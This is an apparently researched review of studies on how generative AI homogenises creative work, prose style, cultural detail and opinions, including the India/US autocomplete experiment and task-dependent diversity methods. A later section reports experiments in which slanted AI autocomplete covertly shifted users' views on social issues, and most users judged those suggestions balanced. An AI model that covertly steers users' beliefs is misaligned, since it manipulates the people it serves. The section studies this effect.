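de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people who used generative AI with people who didn't. They found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity, which publication bias did not explain. A conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts it at d = 0.334, meaning that the two groups' averages differ by about a third of a standard deviation. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen similarity score from the AI group is higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

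According to Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026), the effect was strongest when people proposed solutions to a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, which limited what counted as a sensible answer. People probably rely more on a model's suggestions for such tasks. There was no strong evidence that the effect differed among writing, visual art and open-ended exercises such as finding uses for a paperclip.

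An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger loss of variety, 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). By the same bell-curve calculation, that corresponds to 73% instead of 59%. The estimate from 19 studies is the better guide. The earlier one rests on only six comparisons from four studies, one of which was Doshi and Hauser's, and leaving out one extreme result lowers it to 0.66. Another of the four studies seems to have compared people's stories with stories by 60 models, which would measure the models' own narrowness rather than their effect on users.

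The evidence that AI improves individual work is mixed, especially for stories. Holzner and colleagues found a gain of 0.27 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.53) across all creative tasks. For creative writing, the gain was only 0.05 (−0.41 to 0.51), so assistance could have helped or harmed. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a review of 44 studies, reports a larger overall gain of 0.54 (0.27 to 0.81) but warns of possible publication bias. In Holzner and colleagues' analysis, laypeople gained the most, while participants with academic or business backgrounds showed no clear benefit. This again suggests that a model helps most when a person's own ideas are weaker.

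### After people stop using the model

If people pick up a model's habits, their ideas could remain similar even when they work alone. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 students who listed creative uses for everyday objects. About half used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6, and everyone worked without it on days 1, 7 and 30. The table shows the average similarity of the ideas within each group.

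| | Day 1 | Days 2–6 | Day 7 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never used ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.30–0.48 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Used ChatGPT on days 2–6 | 0.35 | 0.45–0.59 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The students in the ChatGPT group had lost their advantage in creativity by day 7, but their ideas were still more alike on day 30.

The result is weaker than it looks. The gap between the groups grew from 0.03 on day 7 to 0.06 on day 30, but a habit picked up from ChatGPT should fade with time. The follow-up also used only one object, a sponge, and had about 30 students in each group, so a few students who happened to think of the same uses could have shifted the average.

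A larger study by Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, points to a different cause. Over three rounds, some participants saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, some saw seven strategies for thinking of their own ideas, and the rest had no help. After a one-minute game of Snake, everyone worked on a new object alone. Neither kind of help made people more original in this last round, but the strategies made their ideas more similar. GPT-4o had based these strategies on an established brainstorming technique called SCAMPER. People who all learn the same technique from a teacher might also come up with similar ideas, so the effect may not be specific to AI. Because the test came only a minute later, it can't show whether the effect lasts.

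de Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of persistence in the few studies that tested for it, and call the evidence preliminary.

### Whether using different models would help

Doshi and Hauser gave all their writers the same model. Using several models might not add much variety, since different models often give similar answers to open-ended prompts. Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, gave three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The tasks were to list unusual uses for objects, write a chain of associated words, and name ten unrelated words. For the main comparison they used only seven models, each from a different developer, so that closely related models wouldn't exaggerate the similarity.

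The table gives the results from the preprint *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025). Originality measures the distance in meaning between a response and the prompt or, in the last two tests, between the words within a response. Variety is the average distance in meaning between responses from different models or different people.

| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Variety: models | Variety: people |
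|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chain | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

A typical model was about as original as a typical person, and scored higher on two of the three tests. But the models' responses were much more alike than people's. Five Llama models were almost exactly as varied as models from seven different developers (0.441 and 0.445 on a longer version of the first test), so switching to another company's model would give a writer little extra variety.

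Some of the difference on the first test came from phrasing. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers, the gap halved, but the models' answers still varied less than people's (0.708 versus 0.850).

Telling the models to be bold and original, and promising them $200 for the top score, raised variety on the first test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below people's 0.738. Telling them to be bland also raised it, to 0.492, so part of the increase may have come simply from changing the prompt. Dolan's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (2026) reports that here too, raising the temperature soon produced gibberish.

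### From experiments to society

These experiments all used models that are now old, but the problem seems to persist in newer ones. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people had posted on a Reddit writing forum. The models' plots were consistently more alike than the people's, and the most advanced models in particular tended towards one generic story. Raising the temperature or telling a model what to avoid made little difference.

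Other evidence is more favourable to the models. In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), models continued the same partly written stories several times, and most models produced varied continuations. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception: its continuations converged strongly in 70% of cases at the third paragraph. The two findings are compatible, since a model could continue a given story in many ways and still start most of its own stories alike. Holzner and colleagues' review also includes a study of five models and 467 people. According to the study's title, models' collective creativity is comparable to humans'.

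The experiments probably overstate the loss of variety in a society where only some people use AI. Suppose two stories become more alike only if both writers used the same model. If half of all writers use it, a quarter of pairs are affected. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, nearly nine in ten writers with access used GPT-4, so more than three quarters of pairs in that group were affected. If half of all writers use AI but are spread evenly over four models with nothing in common, the share falls to a sixteenth. Wenger and Kenett's results suggest that real models have a lot in common, so the share is probably closer to a quarter.

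Real writers can also do things the experiment didn't allow, such as describing their own characters to the model, rejecting its suggestions and revising over weeks, which could bring more of their own material into the story. Doshi and Hauser note that a short idea may have less influence on a long story. They also didn't test the effect of getting ideas from other people. Psychologists have long known that seeing examples limits what people come up with next, so some of the similarity may come from being shown any idea at all.

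Outside the laboratory, de Rooij and Biskjaer found a small but significant loss of variety in studies of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, though there were few such studies. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues examined personal statements by 372,793 college applicants. After language models became widely available, the wording became more varied while the ideas became more alike, so measuring vocabulary alone would have suggested that the statements were becoming more diverse. The Olmo models' stories changed in the same way during post-training. A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the change in the statements, since applicants may have had other reasons to write about similar things.

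## Edited prose: what happens to personal style

Many people write their own text and ask a model only to polish it. The ideas stay their own, so stories edited this way needn't share a plot, but the model still chooses many of the words. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, examines how this affects style. It covers more than 880,000 texts from seven collections, tracking trends before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and reporting experiments in which models rewrite human texts.

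### Rewriting the same texts

The researchers took 1,000 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT was released. Three models rewrote them under neutral instructions, such as to rephrase the text or use the best grammar. The researchers compared each rewrite with its original, so differences between authors or topics can't explain the results.

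The rewrites mostly kept the original content. The similarity score between an original and its rewrite was above 0.95 in 87% of cases, and when four of the researchers compared 20 pairs of Reddit texts, they rated the similarity 2.97 out of 3. But the writer's voice was often lost. In one story, the narrator is strapped to a chair but can still turn from side to side. When asked for an academic style, GPT-3.5 wrote that "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained".

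To measure style, the researchers averaged five measures of a text's complexity, including the share of its words that are distinct and the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated the variance of this score across texts. Variance can fall without writing becoming simpler. If one writer uses 50 different words per 100 and another uses 70, and editing brings them to 55 and 65, the average is still 60. Halving the gap between them cuts the variance by 75%, because variance squares each distance from the average.

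The table shows how the variance changed under two of the instructions.

| Model | Instruction | Abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Best grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro | Best grammar | −18% | −24% |
| Llama 3 70B | Rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3 70B | Best grammar | +23% | −24% |

Sourati and colleagues report significant reductions of 21% to 50%, which means a text's typical distance from the average shrank by 11% to 29%. The 16% reduction could be due to chance, and two statistical tests give conflicting results for the 23% increase. That increase came from the same model and the same abstracts as the 29% reduction, so the effect depends partly on what the writer asks for. All three models are now old, and the researchers kept every change, but a careful writer can reject some.

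Writers' use of "I" and "we", of conversational phrases such as "you know", and of emotional language also became more uniform, according to *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?* (2026), an article from the researchers' university. Rewritten texts contained slightly more emotional language on average, but people expressed emotion in more similar ways.

### Guessing who wrote a text

People's writing gives clues about who they are. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict writers' traits from original texts, then ran the same programs on rewritten versions. The texts were speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, 2,348 student essays, 711 reactions to news articles, and Facebook posts. The politicians' age, gender and party were on record, and the other writers had filled in questionnaires about their personality, empathy or moral values.

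The table gives the programs' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a program's guesses that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The last column shows the share of the programs' advantage over random guessing that disappeared.

| Trait | Random guessing | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |
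| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 47% |
| Party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 36% |

The researchers report an average drop of 6 percentage points. Because the programs were never far above chance, they lost between a third and most of their advantage over it. The figures for empathy are the least reliable, because only 57 people wrote the 711 reactions.

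The new mistakes were mostly systematic. After rewriting, the programs more often classified authors as older and as Democrats, and these were the largest shifts. They also classified authors as male more often and rated them as more concerned with morality, more open and agreeable, less extraverted and, on most measures, less empathic. The researchers describe the resulting profile as politically liberal, but the speeches go back to the 1870s, when the Democrats were not the more liberal party.

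A third study looked at individual clues to a writer's gender and personality. In the original texts, women used more negative emotion words than men, and people higher in openness used more long words. Both links disappeared after rewriting. Other links remained, including the one between neuroticism and negative emotion words (a correlation of 0.19 before and 0.20 after).

Some of the links that the researchers count as lost hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which made it statistically insignificant. A correlation of 0.064 explains only 0.4% of the variation between people, so it was little use for predicting an individual's personality, though researchers who compare thousands of texts do use links this weak.

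### Trends since ChatGPT's release

The rewriting experiment isolates the model's effect on a text, but it can't measure how often people use models this way. To investigate that, Sourati and colleagues analyzed 318,490 Reddit stories and 80,238 abstracts from 2018 to November 2024, and 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch up to November 2023. They calculated how much the texts varied in complexity each month and estimated the share written by AI with Binoculars, a program that flags unusually predictable writing.

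Variance declined after ChatGPT's release in all three collections. In the abstracts, it was already falling before the release and then fell nearly three times as fast. Reddit showed no significant trend before the release. Only Patch showed a significant immediate drop, and its later decline was barely significant.

The share of AI-written texts also helped predict later changes in variance on Reddit and among abstracts, though not on Patch, perhaps because editors there already enforce a consistent style. The Reddit result is fragile because the analysis allows for effects up to 20 months later, which required estimating 41 coefficients from 62 months of data. Even a reliable prediction wouldn't prove that AI caused the decline. For example, a forum could attract newcomers who use AI more but would have written alike even without it.

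Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, then compared the words in its continuations with those in the journalists' own. In English, "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's continuations but only 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with similar meanings were among the words the model favoured most in 24 of the 34 languages.

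Juzek then counted how often the 20 words that the model overused most in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, use of these words rose by an average of 15.1%, while use of words that the model and journalists had used equally often fell by 4.5%. The overused words rose in 26 languages, most of all in Romanian (89%), and fell in eight, including Persian (33%) and Japanese (30%). With 50 words per language instead of 20, the average rise was 9.9%.

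Juzek calls the findings correlational. Many of the words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT, and the mix of news sites in the data changes from year to year. The increase is also small for a reader. A word that appeared 20 times in a million words would now appear 23 times. Juzek adds that the result doesn't mean languages are becoming more similar overall. The words that models favour most also differ. GPT's ranking of words correlated at 0.85 with a Claude model's but only 0.46 with a Gemini model's, so writers who use different models may not all shift towards the same words.

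### Scientific articles

*AI与人* (Liu Xia, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes a study of more than 400,000 articles in the Web of Science database. After ChatGPT's release, scientists published more articles each, and the articles became more alike in content and style. The timing is consistent with AI having caused these changes, but other studies suggest that part of the trend began before ChatGPT's release.

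*More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) compared more than 26,000 papers in eight fields with papers from the preceding five years. It used the same number of earlier papers for every year, since a growing literature would otherwise offer more chances of a match. The share of a paper's text that closely resembled a passage in the earlier papers averaged 0.43% in 2015–2020 and 1.34% in 2025. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have started it, though it may have sped it up.

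*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found a similar pattern at a leading conference on human–computer interaction. The share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020. It rose to 0.42–0.45% from 2021 to 2025, then returned to 0.39% in 2026, when AI use was probably at its highest.

Studies that separate AI-assisted papers from others are more informative. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) made this comparison for papers from outside the United States. After 2022, the AI-assisted papers moved closer to American scientific English than the others did. The effect was small, and there was no sign of a gap opening earlier. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a test in which a model rewrote papers to get better reviews from an AI reviewer, and the papers became 6.5% more similar to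 one another.

A strong effect on each edited text can still be hard to see across a whole field. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* estimates, from sudden jumps in the use of certain words, that language models processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. At that minimum, both abstracts in a random pair would have been processed by a model only about 2% of the time (0.135²).

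### What writers and readers gain and lose

In mathematics, some of the variety that training removed consisted of wrong answers. Similarly, some differences in style are ones that writers would gladly lose. Someone who writes in a second language may use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences than they would in their first. If a model brings their prose closer to that of native speakers, the variance in complexity falls, so a fall in variance can reflect the removal of a disadvantage as well as a loss of personal style.

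There is evidence of this gain in science. *Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (2024) found that abstracts by non-native English speakers improved in quality and readability after ChatGPT's release. The scores came from Grammarly, which checks writing against its own rules, so they partly reward conformity to those rules. *Opinion paper*, an article on generative AI and the quantitative study of science, calls AI a linguistic equalizer because most of the recent increase in the complexity of abstracts came from non-native speakers.

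Editors and reviewers can now learn less from good prose. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* describes a study of more than two million preprints (papers posted before peer review). More complex writing used to go with a higher chance of publication, but among AI-assisted preprints it goes with a lower one. Reviewers who relied on polished writing now have to judge the research itself, which takes longer but is fairer to scientists whose English is weak.

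Rewriting may also protect privacy. Sourati and colleagues note that weaker clues about an author make surveillance and discrimination harder. However, their programs were trained only on original texts, and they still did better than chance on rewritten ones. A program trained on rewritten texts might find new clues. Writers also can't choose which clues disappear. Someone might reasonably ask a model to edit a message to hide emotional distress, but the link between neuroticism and negative emotion words was among those that survived.

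Sourati and colleagues warn that more uniform writing could make it harder for clinicians to detect depression or suicidal thoughts, but this harm is uncertain because none of their seven collections consists of patients' writing. The harm to research on language and personality is better established, since programs built on unedited text become less accurate when applied to edited text and make errors in predictable directions. Researchers who collect new texts can ask participants not to use AI, but they can't do that for posts already online.

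### Avoiding words that sound like AI

Some people now change their writing so that it isn't mistaken for AI output. Liu Xia reports that more and more people avoid words and sentence patterns associated with AI. One person interviewed in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) avoids em dashes and second-guesses his own wording.

The best-known example is "delve", which spread through scientific abstracts after ChatGPT's release and then declined once researchers identified it as a sign of AI use. *Opinion paper* suggests that authors may have become wary of the word or that newer models may have used it less. Either change could also help explain why shared phrasing became less common again at the human–computer interaction conference in 2026.

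Avoiding the habits of AI writing probably does little to restore variety, because people can avoid only the ones they have heard about. Juzek notes that other words typical of AI text kept rising after the conspicuous ones declined. Models also use "is" and "are" less often than people do, and both words have become less common in abstracts, a change few authors would think to resist. Avoidance also has a downside for people who don't use AI, since a writer who has always liked em dashes may give them up to avoid suspicion.

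## Autocomplete in India and the United States: cultural convergence

Unlike an editing tool, autocomplete offers words while the writer is still deciding what to say, so it can affect the content as well as the style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested how suggestions from the same model affect writers in India and the United States.

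The researchers recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each person wrote four English texts of at least 50 words: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI suggestions. The others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o when they paused, and could accept them with the tab key. The researchers told the model the topic but not the writer's country.

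| | Indians alone | Indians with suggestions | Americans alone | Americans with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 36 | 29 | 29 |
| Average time per text | 278 s | 180 s | 232 s | 161 s |
| Suggestions accepted, average per text | – | 25% | – | 19% |
| Share of the final text from suggestions | – | 53% | – | 42% |
| Texts with at least one modified suggestion | – | 63.5% | – | 59.4% |

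In total, participants accepted 1,476 of 12,015 suggestions, or 12.3%. The averages per text are higher, probably because people who accepted many suggestions finished after seeing fewer of them.

Suggestions saved Indians 99 seconds per text and Americans 71, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both groups, the average saving was about 15 seconds per accepted suggestion. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because Americans had a higher writing speed per accepted suggestion. That measure divides a person's writing speed, including the words they typed themselves, by the number of suggestions they accepted. If two people write equally fast and one accepts four suggestions while the other accepts six, the second gets a lower score. Since Indians accepted more suggestions, their lower score doesn't show that each suggestion helped them less.

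### Whether the texts became more alike

The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's text on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. Similarity also rose within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans.

To find out whose writing had shifted toward the other group's, the researchers compared each country's assisted texts with the other's unassisted texts. Suggestions brought Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unassisted writing, and Americans' writing 0.12 closer to Indians'. The difference between the two figures is uncertain because the significance tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, even though only 118 people wrote them. Indians also used more of the suggested text, which could explain part of the difference.

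A program trained to guess the writer's country gives better evidence that cultural differences shrank. Its accuracy was 90.6% on unassisted texts and 83.5% on assisted ones. On the emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60.0%. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time. The emails don't describe food or festivals, so the lost clues must have been in how people wrote. That loss may not matter much to someone writing a request for leave.

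Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the convergence, since errors fell by similar amounts in both groups. Indians' vocabulary was less varied than Americans' without suggestions but about as varied with them. Writers may therefore welcome some of the convergence, as scientists who write in a second language may welcome edits to their prose.

### What happened to Diwali

The loss of detail is harder to defend. One Indian who wrote without suggestions about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who wrote with suggestions, described lights, sweets, new clothes, gifts and family gatherings, and called it a time of "happiness and warmth". Much of this second text could also describe Christmas. It is accurate and mentions lamps and the custom of cleaning the house, but it leaves out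 the worship.

These texts are by two different people and were chosen to illustrate the effect. Other examples in the paper's appendix show it less clearly. One person who had suggestions wrote that the harvest festival Pongal honours the sun god, which the unassisted example doesn't mention. Another described offering a special dish to the deities at Ugadi, a new year festival. Agarwal and colleagues didn't count how often religious or regional details disappeared, so the size of the loss is unknown.

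There is little evidence that suggestions changed which favourites people chose. GPT-4o's first festival suggestion was always Christmas, but the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas barely changed (3 of 24 without suggestions and 5 of 36 with them). Three people chose sushi with suggestions and none without. The paper reports that the share who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% without suggestions to 44% (16 of 36) with them. However, its appendix lists 16 different Indian names, chosen by 23 people. The researchers seem to have counted names instead of writers, and the correct share with suggestions is 64%, higher than the 54% without them.

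### Why one default serves people unequally

When an Indian user types "S" to begin the name of the film star Shah Rukh Khan, autocomplete may suggest Shaquille O'Neal or Scarlett Johansson, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Writing Tools May Erase Cultural Nuances*. In the experiment, no Indian participant wrote about the first public figure autocomplete suggested.

Suppose it takes 12 seconds to type a phrase and 2 seconds to read a suggestion for it. If the suggestion fits 40% of Americans, it saves Americans 2.8 seconds on average (0.4 × 12 − 2). If it fits only 10% of Indians, it slows Indians down by 0.8 seconds on average (2 − 0.1 × 12). An Indian writer could still save 10 seconds by accepting a phrase that doesn't quite fit. Unlike people close to the default, those furthest from it therefore have to choose between speed and accuracy.

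The experiment only weakly supports the claim that Indians had to edit more. The researchers report a significant difference between 63.5% and 59.4%, but they resampled their data 100 times and tested the resamples as if they were new observations. With 144 Indian and 116 American texts, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. The mismatched first suggestions are better evidence of an unequal burden.

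A default that depends on the writer would help. Making suggestions more random wouldn't solve the problem, because a festival drawn from a worldwide list would rarely be the right one for anybody. GPT-4o did switch to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context, but the writer had to supply that context first.

### Whether current models adapt to a country

Models seem to contain more information about cultural differences than their default answers show. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested whether models internally represent countries as more similar when people in those countries give more similar answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. Across 43 countries, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes an earlier test of five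 GPT models, whose answers were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country brought the later versions' answers closer to local values for 71% to 81% of countries.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on 101 questions from the same survey, in seven languages and for 13 countries. It measured the distance between a model's answer and the local population's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models answered in English with no country named, the distance was 0.31 to 0.37. The table shows how much four kinds of prompt reduced this distance; negative numbers mean it grew.

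| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Model plays a local person | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Writing in Hindi or saying "I'm from India" therefore does little to bring a model's answers closer to Indian opinion. Asking for a prediction works better for three of the four models, but an ordinary user has no reason to phrase a request that way.

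None of these distances could be zero where people disagree, because the researchers compared a single answer with a whole population's answers. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, even the majority's answer has a distance of 0.4. A model could match the population only by varying its answers in the same proportions, which is distributional pluralism.

Language models' personal advice also tends to follow Western values. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, such as arranged marriage, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (most collectivist) to 5 (most individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared these scores with national survey results converted to the same scale. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist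 than the survey results. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria, 0.82 for India and 0.68 for Germany. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist.

The exact sizes of these gaps mean little. The study compares advice about arranged marriage with survey answers about divorce, for example, so a 3 on one scale needn't equal a 3 on the other. Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes in the training data. But a model that gave everyone similar advice would also look too individualist for Nigeria and not individualist enough for Japan.

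Matching a country's average isn't always a good goal either. The largest gap among the ten dilemmas (1.85 points) concerned women's careers after marriage. An Indian woman who wants to keep working may not want advice that reflects what most Indians think, and a model that always gave the national majority's view would hide each country's minority views.

### Suggestions that argue for one side

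Autocomplete can also change what people say they believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely to express the same view in a survey afterwards.

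*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by a team led from Cornell University. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote alone, one received suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, and one read a list of the model's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people who received the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote alone. The suggestions shifted views more than the list did, so the arguments alone don't explain the effect.

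The second experiment involved 1,097 people, whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier, and four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The opinions of people who received suggestions from the assistant, this time GPT-4, moved towards its position, while those of people without it did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

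In the first experiment, even the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions shifted their opinions. This may be because they still thought about the suggestions they rejected. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with AI spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on evaluating and developing the ones the AI suggests.

How long the shift lasts is unknown. Liu Xia writes that it was still present weeks later, but seems to have misunderstood the second experiment. Its gap of several weeks came before the writing task, and Dolan reports that the researchers measured only short-term effects.

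These experiments measured the effect of slant (which side the suggestions support) but not of narrowness (how similar the suggestions are). To separate the two, researchers would need a slanted assistant and a balanced one, each in two versions: one that repeats the same few arguments and one that varies them. The Indian experiment combined slant and narrowness. GPT-4o's suggestions leaned towards American culture without any instruction to do so, and they were narrow, since the first festival it suggested was always Christmas.

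A slant that moves everyone in the same direction doesn't necessarily make people agree more. Suppose opinions average 3 on the five-point scale and an assistant argues for 5. If everyone moves up by 0.45 points, people disagree as much as before, except that those already near 5 can't move that far. If everyone moves 22.5% of the way towards 5, the average also rises by 0.45, but the spread of opinions shrinks by 22.5%. The reported average shift fits either case, so it shows that a widely used model could change public opinion, but not that it would make opinion more uniform.

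### Will cultures become more alike?

Rios-Sialer predicts that many small losses of variety will add up until people find it harder to interpret their own experiences or imagine alternatives. In an article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife college, Zhivar Sourati, who led the study of edited prose, says he expects the effect to reach even people who don't use AI, because they will feel pressure to speak and think like those around them. Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which Westernized writing goes online and becomes training data for later models.

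AI systems may produce generic content even without retraining. The News Minute's *AI-induced cultural stagnation is no longer speculation* describes a study in which this happened when the systems ran repeatedly on their own. No people chose or changed the results, so the study provides little evidence of how a society would respond.

Others expect culture to resist convergence. Liu Xia summarizes a Nature report of 1 September 2026 that collected views on both sides. In it, the cognitive anthropologist Alberto Acerbi notes that during globalization, some large-scale measures of variety, such as the number of languages, have fallen while new cultures have kept appearing on a smaller scale. People also want to be distinctive, especially when others might mistake their words for a machine's.

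*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), which Acerbi also co-wrote, argues that intelligent machines change how cultural variation arises, how it spreads and which parts of it survive. If so, earlier globalization may be a poor guide to their effects, because radio and television spread culture without generating it.

In a simple model, the outcome depends on how strongly work is pulled towards a common default and how much new variation people add. Suppose that everyone's work moves a tenth of the way towards the default each year, which reduces the variance to 81% of its previous value (0.9²), while new ideas add 0.19. The variance settles at 1, where gains equal losses. If AI doubles the pull to a fifth, the variance settles at 0.19/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.53. But if people also respond by producing twice as much new variation, it settles at 0.38/0.36, or about 1.06.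 Flattening and resistance are both possible, and neither side has measured these rates.

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) uses computer simulations to study when AI would lead to "cultural collapse". It distinguishes people who use AI to complement their own work from people who use it as a substitute. The title suggests that competition between groups could protect variety if groups that keep variety do better than groups that lose it.

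Even if overall variety recovered, particular languages and traditions could still be lost. A new online subculture doesn't replace a language for the people who spoke it. "Once they disappear, we can't get them back," one researcher says of languages and traditions in another USC Dornsife article.

### What long-term data would be needed

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to follow the same communities for years, starting before most people there use AI, and know who uses which model, how much and in which language. They would also need a comparison group, which a company could provide by introducing autocomplete in randomly chosen regions first, or by giving some users suggestions suited to their country and others the usual default.

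The measurements should include work in local languages, since the Indian experiment used only English. People from each community should judge which details matter. Researchers would have to count new practices as well as lost ones, and measure variety both within and between communities. Regular samples written without AI would show whether people keep the patterns they picked up from a model.

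Researchers studying attitudes would need to question people again months later. If a shift of half a point had faded to a tenth of a point by then, and opinions had a standard deviation of 1.2, they would need about 2,260 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the remaining shift. Comparing just two groups would take about 4,500 people, well above the 2,582 in both 2026 experiments combined.

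## Widening answers only where variety is wanted

The same chatbot may be asked for sums, dates and birthday poems, so a change that makes all its answers more varied could improve the poems but introduce errors into the sums. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta and MIT (2026) tried to add variety only to the answers that benefit from it. The lead author, Shomik Jain, also co-wrote the proposal for hiring lotteries.

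Functional diversity means the differences between answers that a user would find meaningful. These depend on the request, so the paper defines functional diversity separately for eight kinds of task, ranging roughly from those with answers anyone can check to those with answers nobody can.

| Kind of task | Example | Meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
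| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | Another option |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method |
| Problem with many solutions | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Another solution or method |
| Factual information | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective |
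| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Another tone, genre, theme or structure |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another view |

### How the method works

The model first reads the prompt and a list of the eight categories, then picks the category for that prompt. The software then adds an instruction that describes the kind of variety suited to that category and asks for several responses. It can request them all at once, or one at a time with the earlier responses kept in the conversation.

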